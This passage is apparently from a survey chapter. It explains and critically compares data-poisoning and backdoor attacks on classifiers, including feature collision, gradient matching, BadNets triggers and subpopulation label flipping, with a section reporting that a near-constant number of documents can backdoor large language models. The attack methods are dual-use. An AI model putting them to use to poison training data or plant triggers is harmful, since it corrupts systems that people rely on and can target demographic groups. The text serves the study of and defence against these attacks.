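Adding poisons helped more than changing each one further. The attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time with three poisons and 58 per cent with ten. With five poisons, raising the pixel limit from 5 per cent of the full range to 30 per cent increased the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to real frogs in the retraining data whose features were close to the target's. Of the two changes, only adding poisons lets the attacker outnumber those frogs.

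They also attacked an object instead of a single image. They replaced f(t) with the average features of several photographs of one car, taken from evenly spaced angles, and tested the poisoned model on angles they had not used. With a frozen extractor and five poisons, using five photographs gave a success rate of almost 50 per cent on the unseen angles, over 16 percentage points more than using one. So the attacker doesn't always need the exact test image, a requirement that was a serious weakness of feature collision. The attacker still needs photographs of that particular car, and the intended damage is limited to it.

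### Working through the target's loss

Polytope attacks arrange features and rely on training to do the rest. The attacker's actual aim is a low loss on the target when it carries the wrong label, y′, after the victim has trained on the poisons. This is an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose poisons to minimise L(t, y′; θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on the poisoned data

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker optimizes the poisons at the outer level, and the victim trains the model at the inner level. Solving the problem directly would require training a whole network to evaluate each small change to a poison, so attackers use approximations.

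Koh and Liang's influence functions estimate the result of retraining from the model that the victim would otherwise have. Let n be the number of training examples, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the attacker replaces a training image z with an altered version z′, the loss on the target changes by approximately

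−(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)]

The term in brackets is the change in this image's contribution to the gradient. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts it into a shift in the trained parameters, with smaller shifts in directions where the loss curves steeply. Multiplying by the target's gradient ∇L(t) turns that shift into a change in the target's loss. In this formula L(t) uses the correct label, so the attacker wants it to rise.

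Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. Training makes θ the average of ten numbers. If that average is 0 and the target is 1, the target's loss is 0.5. The formula predicts that lowering one of the ten numbers by 1 will raise this loss by 0.1, but the actual rise is 0.105.

Koh and Liang used the derivative of this estimate with respect to the pixels to choose small changes to a training image, retraining as they went. The method suits their dog-and-fish task, which trains only the final layer. It is much less suited to a full network, where H has millions of rows and the loss has many minima, so a small change in the data may not lead to a nearby set of parameters.

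In *MetaPoison*, Huang and colleagues simulated a little training instead. They took a partly trained surrogate, ran two training steps on data that included the poisons, measured the target's loss with the wrong label, and backpropagated that loss through both steps to the poisons' pixels. They averaged the resulting gradients over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, so that the poisons would not depend on any single stage. Geiping and colleagues describe this as the first attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They put its computation at the equivalent of nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

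### Gradient matching

A copy of the target with the wrong label would, at each training step, contribute a gradient that pulls the parameters towards the wrong answer. Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, produces a similar pull from images that keep their correct labels. The attacker takes images from the class that the target is supposed to join and alters their pixels to minimise

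1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖)

Here g′ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients because their size varies too much during training.

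The victim uses gradient descent, which subtracts a small multiple α of the training gradient G from the parameters at each step. To a first approximation, this changes the attacker's loss by −α(g′ · G). When the cosine between g′ and G is positive, a step the victim takes to fit the training data also makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose g′ is (3, 4), the clean data contribute a gradient of (1, −1), and α is 0.1. Then g′ · G is −1, so the attacker's loss rises by about 0.1. If the poisons add (0.3, 0.4), the training gradient becomes (1.3, −0.6), the product becomes 1.5, and the attacker's loss falls by about 0.15. The poisons' gradient is only about a third as long as the clean one, but it reverses the step's effect on the attacker's loss.

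The approximation holds only for small steps. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls whenever αK < cos γ · ‖g′‖/‖G‖, where γ is the angle between g′ and G and K limits how fast the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. (The main text of their paper inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof has it correct.) If the angle stays safely below 90 degrees for the rest of training, the parameters approach a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero, though the model may not give the wrong answer there.

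The angle may not stay below 90 degrees, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one fixed set of trained parameters, while the victim starts from random ones and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. It stayed positive throughout in a poisoned ResNet-18, but in a clean one it started positive and then turned negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

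The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture, but not its starting weights, the order of the data or the rest of the training set. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images can make the attack much less effective unless the attacker allows for it. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, the success rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the victim cropped and flipped its images. It recovered to 91 per cent when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons.

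On ResNet-18, under the same limits, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time, *MetaPoison* 43 per cent and the Bullseye objective 4 per cent. On a six-layer network with larger pixel changes, gradient matching reached 86 per cent and the Bullseye objective 79 per cent, so the two differ mainly on deeper networks. These rates come from ten targets, with eight models retrained for each. The result for *MetaPoison* may be a little low, because Huang and colleagues had tuned it for smaller pixel changes combined with a shift in colour. All five people who wrote *MetaPoison* also worked on *Witches' Brew*, so the comparison is not an attempt to discredit a rival method.

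Gradient matching also needed little enough computation to use on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Geiping and colleagues made the poisons in under four hours on one graphics processor, using a public pre-trained model. With 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 8, the attack succeeded against eight of ten ResNet-18 models, each trained from scratch and tested on a different target. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. This time they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the images and allowed pixel changes of up to 32. The attacker's label came first for the target in one of five training runs and was among the top five in all of them.

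The poisoning rates look tiny because they are percentages of the whole dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, and all the poisons come from one of them. Poisoning 0.05 per cent of the dataset therefore means poisoning about half of that class, and 0.1 per cent means nearly all of it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 1 per cent of the dataset is a tenth of one class.

### The same attacks under common conditions

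Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the newer attacks on the same benchmark as feature collision, with the same targets and pixel limit of 8 out of 255. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the transfer-learning tests, the attacker has a single surrogate, either the victim's own extractor ("known") or a network with a different architecture ("unknown").

| Test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
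|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transfer, known | 22 | 33 | 85 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 26 |
| TinyImageNet, transfer, known | 49 | 14 | 100 | not tested |
| TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown | 2 | 1 | 10.5 | not tested |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 4 | 0 | 44 | 32 |

The ranking changes from row to row. The convex polytope attack beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the extractor, but does much worse on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope, designed for transfer learning, appears to beat gradient matching in the last row, where the victim trains from scratch. That row has only 25 trials per attack, so a 12-point gap could easily be chance.

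The convex polytope attack was designed for unknown extractors, but here it succeeds against them at most 7 per cent of the time. In its original test, the attacker had 18 surrogates and a pixel limit about three times as high, and the victim's retraining images came from the same dataset as its extractor's training images. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's CIFAR-10 poisons on a ResNet-18 with the same architecture as the attacker's but different weights, and Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85 to 10 per cent. Knowing the architecture is therefore of little use to an attacker with only one surrogate. Even rates of 7 to 10 per cent may slightly overstate the attacks' success, because a classifier retrained on 2,500 images makes many mistakes even without poisoning, and some of them will happen to be the one the attacker wanted.

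Using several surrogates also helped gradient matching. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against newly trained ResNet-18 models but 8 per cent of the time against the older VGG11. Poisons made on six surrogates, two from each of the three architectures in the test, succeeded 49 per cent of the time against ResNet-18 and 35 per cent against VGG11.

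Ordinary training choices also affected success rates. The convex polytope attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated a favourable version of its original set-up, in which the attacker knew the extractor. The rate fell to 19 per cent when they switched to the more common training algorithm and cropped and flipped the images. They also varied the size of the dataset while keeping 1 per cent of it poisoned, and found no consistent trend across the attacks. The ranking of two attacks can change as the dataset grows, so results at the same poisoning rate are comparable only if the datasets are also the same size.

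### Why some images are harder to attack

All these success rates are averages over different target images, and success varies widely from image to image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They retrained eight models for each of the 900 combinations of image and class. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the combinations succeeded every time and 17 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time.

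They propose four ways to predict the difficulty of a target without running an attack:

- **Ergodic prediction accuracy** is the share of correct predictions for an image over the whole course of clean training. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. An image that networks get right early and consistently should be hard to poison.
- **Dominant prediction score** is the share of predictions that go to the most common label, right or wrong. A defender can compute it without knowing the true label.
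- **Poisoning distance** is the smallest single step, along the gradient for the wrong label, that makes a clean model give that label. A longer step should mean a harder attack.
- **The budget lower bound** starts from the parameters that this step reaches. Training can settle there only if the poisons cancel the pull of the clean data, and the bound is the smallest share of poisoned data that could do so.

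Ergodic prediction accuracy separated extreme cases well. For each CIFAR-10 class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 images with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the high group and 94 per cent on the low group. The low group includes images that clean models often misclassify, which may exaggerate the gap. A transfer-learning test mostly avoided this problem by using only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In that test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50 per cent of the high group and 95 per cent of the low group. Feature collision succeeded on 1 per cent of the high group and 28 per cent of the low group.

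A model's confidence at the end of training was a poor substitute for ergodic accuracy in predicting which images were easy to attack. In one test, clean models were at least 98 per cent confident about nearly all the images, yet attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time on images with high ergodic accuracy and 91 per cent of the time on those with lower ergodic accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues had more success with the airplanes that their model was least sure of, but the two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues compared only images that the models were very confident about.

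The first two measures give each image a single score, but the attack's difficulty also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. Poisoning distance and the budget lower bound each ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes, although the values varied widely within each class.

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, because success on easy ones alone is little evidence of the threat to the rest. The figure for the hardest targets is relevant when an attacker needs one particular suitcase to pass a scanner. If any of a thousand images would do, the attacker can choose an easy one, so even the average success rate understates the danger.

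Ergodic accuracy predicts success much less well away from the extremes. Over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, so it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in gradient matching's success. The gap between hard and easy images also depends on the poisoning rate. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded on nearly all dog images, hard or easy, while at 0.1 per cent it succeeded 26 per cent of the time on the hard ones and 66 per cent on the easy ones. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, where in one set of attacks gradient matching succeeded 66 per cent of the time on the images that should have been hardest and 25 per cent on those that should have been easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks' predictions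 during training to follow a stable pattern.

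## Backdoor triggers

The attacks on single images described so far do not change the test input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, such as a sticker, a pair of glasses or an odd word. This makes the attack harder to carry out at test time, but the poisons are much easier to prepare. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels, without using a surrogate model or optimisation.

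### How a model learns a trigger

A linear classifier with two features is enough to show how this works. It separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. The feature "shape" is +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, and the feature "sticker" is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker on it and 0 if it does not. The score is

shape + w × sticker

and a positive score means "stop". No sign in the clean data has a sticker, so the clean data do not determine w at all. The attacker now adds pictures of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". Changing the treatment of shape would not fit these pictures without getting clean stop signs wrong, but making w strongly negative fits both. With w = −3, a stop sign with a sticker scores −2 and a stop sign without one still scores +1. The sticker is now enough to produce the answer "speed limit", and accuracy on ordinary signs has not changed.

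Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained real networks this way in *BadNets* (2017). According to Jagielski and colleagues, researchers generally regard this as the first backdoor attack on modern neural networks. In the *BadNets* scenario, the victim pays an outside company to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and then checks its accuracy on clean images. The attacker therefore controls all of the training but has to keep the architecture the victim asked for. They cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, so the ordinary network's weights must also detect it.

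The first experiment in BadNets used handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the clean images. The single-pixel experiment covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The poisoned networks failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09 per cent of the images with the trigger, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network add one to the digit shown, which worked on more than 99 per cent of images. A trigger can therefore change how a network uses the rest of the image instead of overriding it. Poisoned images making up 10 per cent of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

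Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed to detect only the trigger. These filters play the role of w in the toy classifier. Defences such as activation clustering and spectral signatures search a network's internal representations for traces of poisons.

### Stop signs and retrained networks

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs 90 to 94 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, although the only stickers in the training data had been added by computer.

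"BadNets" describes the backdoored networks' accuracy on clean signs as comparable to that of a network without a backdoor. This is true on average, since mean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 percentage points. But with a bomb image as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A customer who checked each class separately would probably have noticed this drop.

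The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on American traffic signs, which they had poisoned to give random wrong answers when the trigger was present, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly and 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. An unpoisoned network retrained the same way scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent, so covering part of the sign explains only a little of the drop. The attacker could strengthen the backdoor by editing the American network before release. Multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent. This edit changes the model directly, so it goes beyond data poisoning.

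### Two kinds of key for a face recognition system

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who can add a few examples to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Their example is an insider who helps collect photographs for a company's face recognition system and wants the system to recognise an intruder as an employee with access to the building.

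The attacker chooses a "key" and designs the backdoor to activate on a set of inputs derived from it. Chen and colleagues tried two designs that differ in the size of this set.

In the input-instance design, the key is one photograph, for example of the intruder. The attacker makes several copies, adds random noise of up to 5 on the 0–255 scale to each pixel, and labels them all with the employee's name. The model should then identify other noisy copies of the same photograph as the employee. Adding five poisoned copies to a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people was enough to create the backdoor.

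In the pattern design, the key is a pattern that the attacker can add to any face. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of adding it:

- **Blending** mixes the whole photograph with a picture k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, by replacing the face x with αk + (1 − α)x. Shafahi and colleagues' watermarking step uses the same formula, but overlays the target image. With 115 poisons, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.
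- **An accessory**, such as a pair of sunglasses, covers only part of the face, and a person can wear it in front of a camera. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisons gave a success rate above 90 per cent.
- **A blended accessory** is a faint version of the sunglasses in the poisons, with α = 0.2, and a solid version at test time. This also took 57 poisons to exceed 90 per cent.

The toy classifier suggests why a faint trigger in training can produce a strong effect later. If the sticker feature is only 0.2 in the poisons, w has to fall below −5 before their predicted class changes. At w = −6, a poison scores −0.2, but a stop sign with a full sticker scores −5.

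The poisoned samples in both designs carry wrong labels. Blending hides the sunglasses, but a checker who knows the employee's face could still see that the photographs show other people. Jagielski and colleagues mention clean-label backdoors, developed later, for attackers who do not control the labels.

### How many poisons a backdoor needs

Jagielski and colleagues cite *BadNets* when they say that backdoor attacks need a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10 or 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues' results, obtained with 57 poisons, or about 0.01 per cent of the dataset, do not support this as a general rule. The poisons make up a larger share of the class they join. The dataset has about 470 images per person on average, so the attacker adds roughly one poison for every eight real photographs of the employee. Training also drew the same number of images for every person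 in each epoch, so the much larger dataset did not dilute the few poisons among one person's photographs.

For language models, even a share of the whole dataset is a misleading measure. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge collection of text, assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

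The largest of these datasets is about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text an attacker needs falls by roughly the same factor. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage, they would have to plant 43 times as many documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be easier to insert into large models than people had believed. Their experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is extrapolation.

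The toy classifier may explain why the number of poisons needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as clean data grows. Clean signs never have stickers, so adding a million more of them does nothing to correct w. A model likewise learns little from clean text about a trigger phrase that almost never occurs in it. This reasoning does not apply to attacks without a trigger, because the poisons then compete with clean examples of the same kind. The majority learner described earlier needed 101 poisons to outvote 100 clean examples, and would need about ten times as many if the group were ten times as large. The nearly constant count for backdoors is therefore not evidence that an attacker can turn a model against a whole demographic group with equally few documents.

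### Whether the attacker needs the test input

Zeng and colleagues class backdoor attacks as sample-level because such attacks need the targeted test instances. This fits Chen and colleagues' input-instance design. The attacker starts from a particular photograph, adds near-copies of it to the training data with the wrong label, and later presents a very similar image. The test input needs no added pattern. Apart from the noise in the copies, this is the crude attack on a known photograph that clean-label methods were meant to replace.

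An attacker who uses a pattern as the trigger does not need the test inputs when preparing the poisons. Chen and colleagues used separate sets of photographs for training, making poisons and testing, and Gu and colleagues also measured success on images that the attacker had not seen. The attacker must eventually get hold of a test input to put the trigger on it, but this happens after training and can be as simple as handing someone a pair of sunglasses. In feature collision, by contrast, the attacker needs the target image before making the first poison.

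Jagielski and colleagues separate these two requirements in a table comparing several attacks. It shows whether each attack works on natural, unmodified test inputs and whether it generalises to inputs that were unknown when the attacker made the poisons. Targeted poisoning works on natural inputs but does not generalise, while their own subpopulation attack does both. The two backdoors in the table generalise but do not work on natural inputs. One has a trigger that looks like a reflection of light, and the other combines natural features such as certain faces. Both are later designs than *BadNets* and Chen and colleagues' pattern design, which would be classified the same way. The input-instance design would be classified like targeted poisoning.

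The number of people a pattern backdoor affects depends on who carries the trigger, even when the poisons and the trained model are the same, so the backdoor alone can't be classed as "sample-level" or "group-level". If q is the share of a group's inputs that contain the trigger at test time, and s is the attack's success rate on those inputs, the attack raises the group's error rate by about q × s, assuming the clean model is nearly always right. When the trigger is a pair of sunglasses that only one intruder wears, q is close to zero for every group. If 20 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another happened to wear the same sunglasses, a success rate of 90 per cent would raise the error rate by about 18 percentage points in the first group and 1.8 in the second.

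An attacker who wants to get into a building has good reason to keep q small. Chen and colleagues count it as a failure if a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, opens the backdoor, because accidental successes would expose the attack and let other people use it. An attacker who wants to harm a group would want q to be large.

### A trigger placed in one group's messages

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to use a trigger against a group. They attacked models that detect abusive language to reduce accuracy and widen the gap between two groups. One dataset contains 16,672 online comments grouped by race (Black or White), and the other contains 6,883 tweets grouped by gender. The attacker can access the training data and knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

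The attacker picks harmless messages associated with what Liang and colleagues call the minority group (Black people in the comments, women in the tweets). They insert a trigger word near the word that identifies the group and change the label from "not abusive" to "abusive". The trigger can be a rare string such as "bb" or "cf", an invented abbreviation such as "blk", or a misspelling of the group's name. Rare strings generally worked better than misspellings.

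Liang and colleagues compared several choices of which messages to poison in the comments dataset. The table gives the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in how often messages are predicted to be "abusive", and the equal opportunity gap, which is the same difference among messages that really are abusive.

| Messages the attacker poisons | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
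|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, harmless | 70.7% | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| Majority, abusive | 71.2% | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Minority, abusive | 74.4% | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Majority, harmless | 74.2% | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| Both groups, harmless | 65.2% | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The two choices with the widest gaps increase the apparent difference in abuse rates between the groups. Relabelling harmless minority messages as abusive makes abuse look more common in the minority, and relabelling abusive majority messages as harmless makes it look less common in the majority. The choice that Liang and colleagues prefer, in the top row, produced the widest gaps. However, poisoning harmless messages from both groups reduced accuracy more, contrary to their claim that their preferred choice did best on every measure.

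The effect on fairness varied greatly between models. On the comments, the demographic parity gap of a standard BERT model grew only from 0.015 to 0.020, although its accuracy fell from 73.6 to 65.2 per cent. The gap should have grown much more if the minority had borne most of the extra errors, as harmless comments marked toxic, so the attack seems to have hurt both groups. For a version of the model trained to reduce bias, the gap rose far more, from 0.011 to 0.103. Both models were weak even before the attack. Only 27.4 per cent of the comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 72.6 per cent of the time, about as often as either clean model.

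The trigger's contribution is also unclear, because Liang and colleagues do not specify whether the test messages contained it. If they did, the results show how the model treats messages containing an attacker's word, which ordinary members of the group would have no reason to write. If they did not, the damage must come mainly from the changed labels, and the attack is closer to label flipping against a subpopulation than to a backdoor. Liang and colleagues lean towards the second reading when they describe the trigger as noise that enhances skewed predictions for the group. They do not report repeating the attack with the same changed labels but no trigger word, which would help settle the question. They also report only the size of each gap, so their figures do not confirm that the minority group fared worse.

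### Facial features as triggers

If a trigger were a feature people naturally have, nobody would need to alter the test input. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, tested triggers that resemble such features: thick dark eyebrows, red lips, glasses and beards. The attacker tampers with a pre-trained feature extractor for faces, not the victim's labelled data, so that a face with the trigger gets features like those of a chosen class. The victim then downloads the extractor and trains a classifier on top of it with clean data.

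Chen, Yin and colleagues reported a test on race classification in which the attacker wanted the classifier to label every face bearing the trigger as "White". The attack's success rate ranged from 99.08 to 99.74 per cent across the other four groups in the dataset (Black, Asian, Indian and "Others"). Accuracy on unaltered faces changed by between −0.87 and +2.21 percentage points, depending on the group. For "Others", accuracy was only 27 per cent, but it was almost as low with the clean extractor, so the attack did not cause the poor result.

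In the q × s estimate, s was almost the same for every group, so any difference in harm would have to come from q, the share of each group that carries the trigger. Chen, Yin and colleagues point out that eyebrow shape, make-up, glasses and facial hair vary with age, culture and gender expression, so some people could set off the backdoor without knowing it. They did not measure how often this happens, because software drew every trigger onto the photographs.

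Other results suggest that natural features did not commonly activate the backdoor. Some of the unaltered test faces must have had thick eyebrows, yet no group's accuracy fell by even one point. When glasses or a beard served as the trigger, overall accuracy on unaltered faces was also within one point of the clean extractor's. The attack method may explain this. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker trains the extractor to give unaltered faces, including those with real beards, the same features as before. An extractor that learns this well has to distinguish a drawn beard from a natural one.

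An attacker could drop this requirement for bearded faces and let real beards trigger the backdoor. The attack would then work on unmodified inputs, including images of people the attacker had never seen. Because the beard would be a shared attribute that defines a subpopulation, this would be a subpopulation attack in Jagielski and colleagues' sense.

### Sorting faces without poisoning

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use "backdoor" for an attack that changes neither the training data nor the model. The attacker can only send images to a deployed classifier and read its outputs. The attacker searches for a mask, a pattern of changes to colour, brightness and shape, that makes those outputs correspond to another distinction the attacker cares about.

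The main target was a commercial classifier that judges whether images are safe to view at work. Cerreta and Costa searched for masks that would make it label faces from one demographic group "normal" and faces from another "not safe for work". The search keeps the masks that separate the groups best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Each search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries. They ran the search three times each for race, age and gender, and tested the best masks on 1,000 new faces, where guessing would be right half the time. The masks separated Black from White faces with 73 to 86 per cent accuracy, but were much less accurate for age (64 to 65 per cent) and gender (64 to 66 per cent).

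Cerreta and Costa attribute the result to biases already present in the classifier. In 12 searches on ethnicity, every mask used "not safe for work" as the output for White faces, and they suggest that the training data may have contained too many unsafe images of White people. They add that this is not enough to establish such a bias. Their preliminary experiment gives further reason for caution, because the same method made a classifier of handwritten digits distinguish the letters A and B with 96 per cent accuracy, and a digit classifier is unlikely to have a bias about letters. The masks for faces may instead exploit the classifier's sensitivity to brightness and colour, which differ between the photographs of the two groups.

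Under the definitions used for poisoning, both target damage and collateral damage are zero, because this attack adds no poisons and leaves the model unchanged. The mask differs from a trigger because the attacker puts it on every face they submit, rather than using it to mark some inputs for special treatment. Protecting the training data would not help the people at risk, whose photographs the attacker sorts by ethnicity with someone else's classifier.

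## Attacks on a subpopulation by flipped labels

Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that can harm a group without the trigger a backdoor needs. The attacker adds examples of the group's members to the training data with a wrong label. If the attack works, belonging to the group is enough for the model to misclassify an example.

The attacker works from their own dataset and can add examples to the victim's training data, but cannot change or remove what is already there.

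### Two ways to choose the group

The first method, FeatureMatch, selects every example with a particular combination of annotations, such as Black women whose education ended with high school. The annotations can be columns in a table, or notes that the attacker adds by hand, such as the colour of each car in a set of photographs. The method suits an attacker who already has a group in mind.

The second method, ClusterMatch, finds groups without annotations:

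1. The attacker trains a network on their own data and records the features that a late layer computes for each example.
2. They compress each list of features to a few numbers (ten in one experiment), keeping the directions in which the data vary most.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the examples into 100 clusters, each with a centre.
4. The attacker picks one cluster. Any new input whose features lie closest to that cluster's centre belongs to the target subpopulation.

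The clusters do not always correspond to groups a person would recognise, but some roughly do. In a dataset of faces, one cluster consisted mostly of older white men and another mostly of bearded or darker-skinned men. An attacker who only wants an easy target may therefore end up harming a demographic group.

Clusters based on the network's features were easier to attack than clusters based on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 per cent with raw pixels and 32.7 per cent with the last layer's features. Varying the number of clusters from 50 to 400 made little difference.

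### Why the damage can stay inside the group

At a poisoning rate of α, the attacker adds α poisons for every group member in the training data. The attacker gives all the poisons the same wrong label, the one that produces the highest loss.

Suppose the toy road-sign classifier has a "member" feature instead of its "sticker" feature, with a value of 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The model can fit the poisons by making the weight on this feature strongly negative, which leaves the scores of non-members unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues similarly attribute the target damage to the flipped labels and the low collateral damage to the choice of group. If the group's members are scattered among similar examples, no such feature is available, and the model has to change its answers for their neighbours too.

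Unlike the sticker, the group also appears in the clean data, where its members' correct labels counteract the poisons. The majority learner described earlier would change its answer for the whole group as soon as the rate passed 1. Real networks also use features that differ between members, so the change is more gradual. Accuracy fell sharply for some groups at a rate of 0.5, but it didn't reach zero for any group even at a rate of 2.

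### Results on four datasets

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets of tables, images and text. UCI Adult contains census data on 48,843 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. UTKFace, with children under 15 removed, contains 20,054 photographs of faces, which the model classifies as male or female. The other two are CIFAR-10, an image dataset, and IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

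The table shows results for ClusterMatch. Target damage is the average over the five worst-hit clusters, and collateral damage is for the same kind of attack at a rate of 1. All damage figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Target damage, rate 0.5 | Target damage, rate 1 | Target damage, rate 2 | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
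| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network, all layers retrained | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, last layers retrained | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, all layers retrained | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

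The most damaging attack on CIFAR-10 used 126 poisons, or 0.5 per cent of the 25,000 training images, and caused 74 per cent target damage on one cluster. Feature collision needed about 50 poisons to change the classification of a single image when the victim retrained every layer. The attacker has an easier task in label flipping because they control the labels.

These figures describe the subpopulations that the attack harmed most. Jagielski and colleagues tabulate results for the worst one, five and ten, but not the average over all 100 clusters. An attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed can look for a vulnerable cluster by testing the attack on their own data first, but an attacker who wants to harm a specific group should expect a smaller effect.

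Picking the worst results also exaggerates them when the groups are small. The 6,054 test faces average about 60 per cluster, so a few chance errors can make a cluster rank as the hardest hit. The clearest case comes from FeatureMatch, where the hardest-hit group in UTKFace was people over 60 in a category that combines Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy on this group fell from 100 to 60 per cent. The worst-case target damage was exactly 40 per cent at all three poisoning rates, as it would be if the group had five test images and the model got two wrong.

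A low collateral damage rate can still mean many errors. In the UTKFace test with all layers retrained, the five worst-hit clusters averaged 38 training images each, which implies about 33 test images each. Target damage of 38.5 per cent is therefore about 13 extra errors per attack, while collateral damage of 2.9 per cent on the other 6,000 or so test images is about 175. Some of those 175 errors may come from ordinary variation between training runs, but the attack probably harmed more people outside the target group than inside it.

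ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. On UCI Adult at a rate of 2, the five worst-hit groups averaged 36.7 per cent target damage with ClusterMatch and 19.5 per cent with FeatureMatch. UTKFace at a rate of 1 was an exception, where ClusterMatch averaged 13.2 per cent and FeatureMatch 14.0 per cent.

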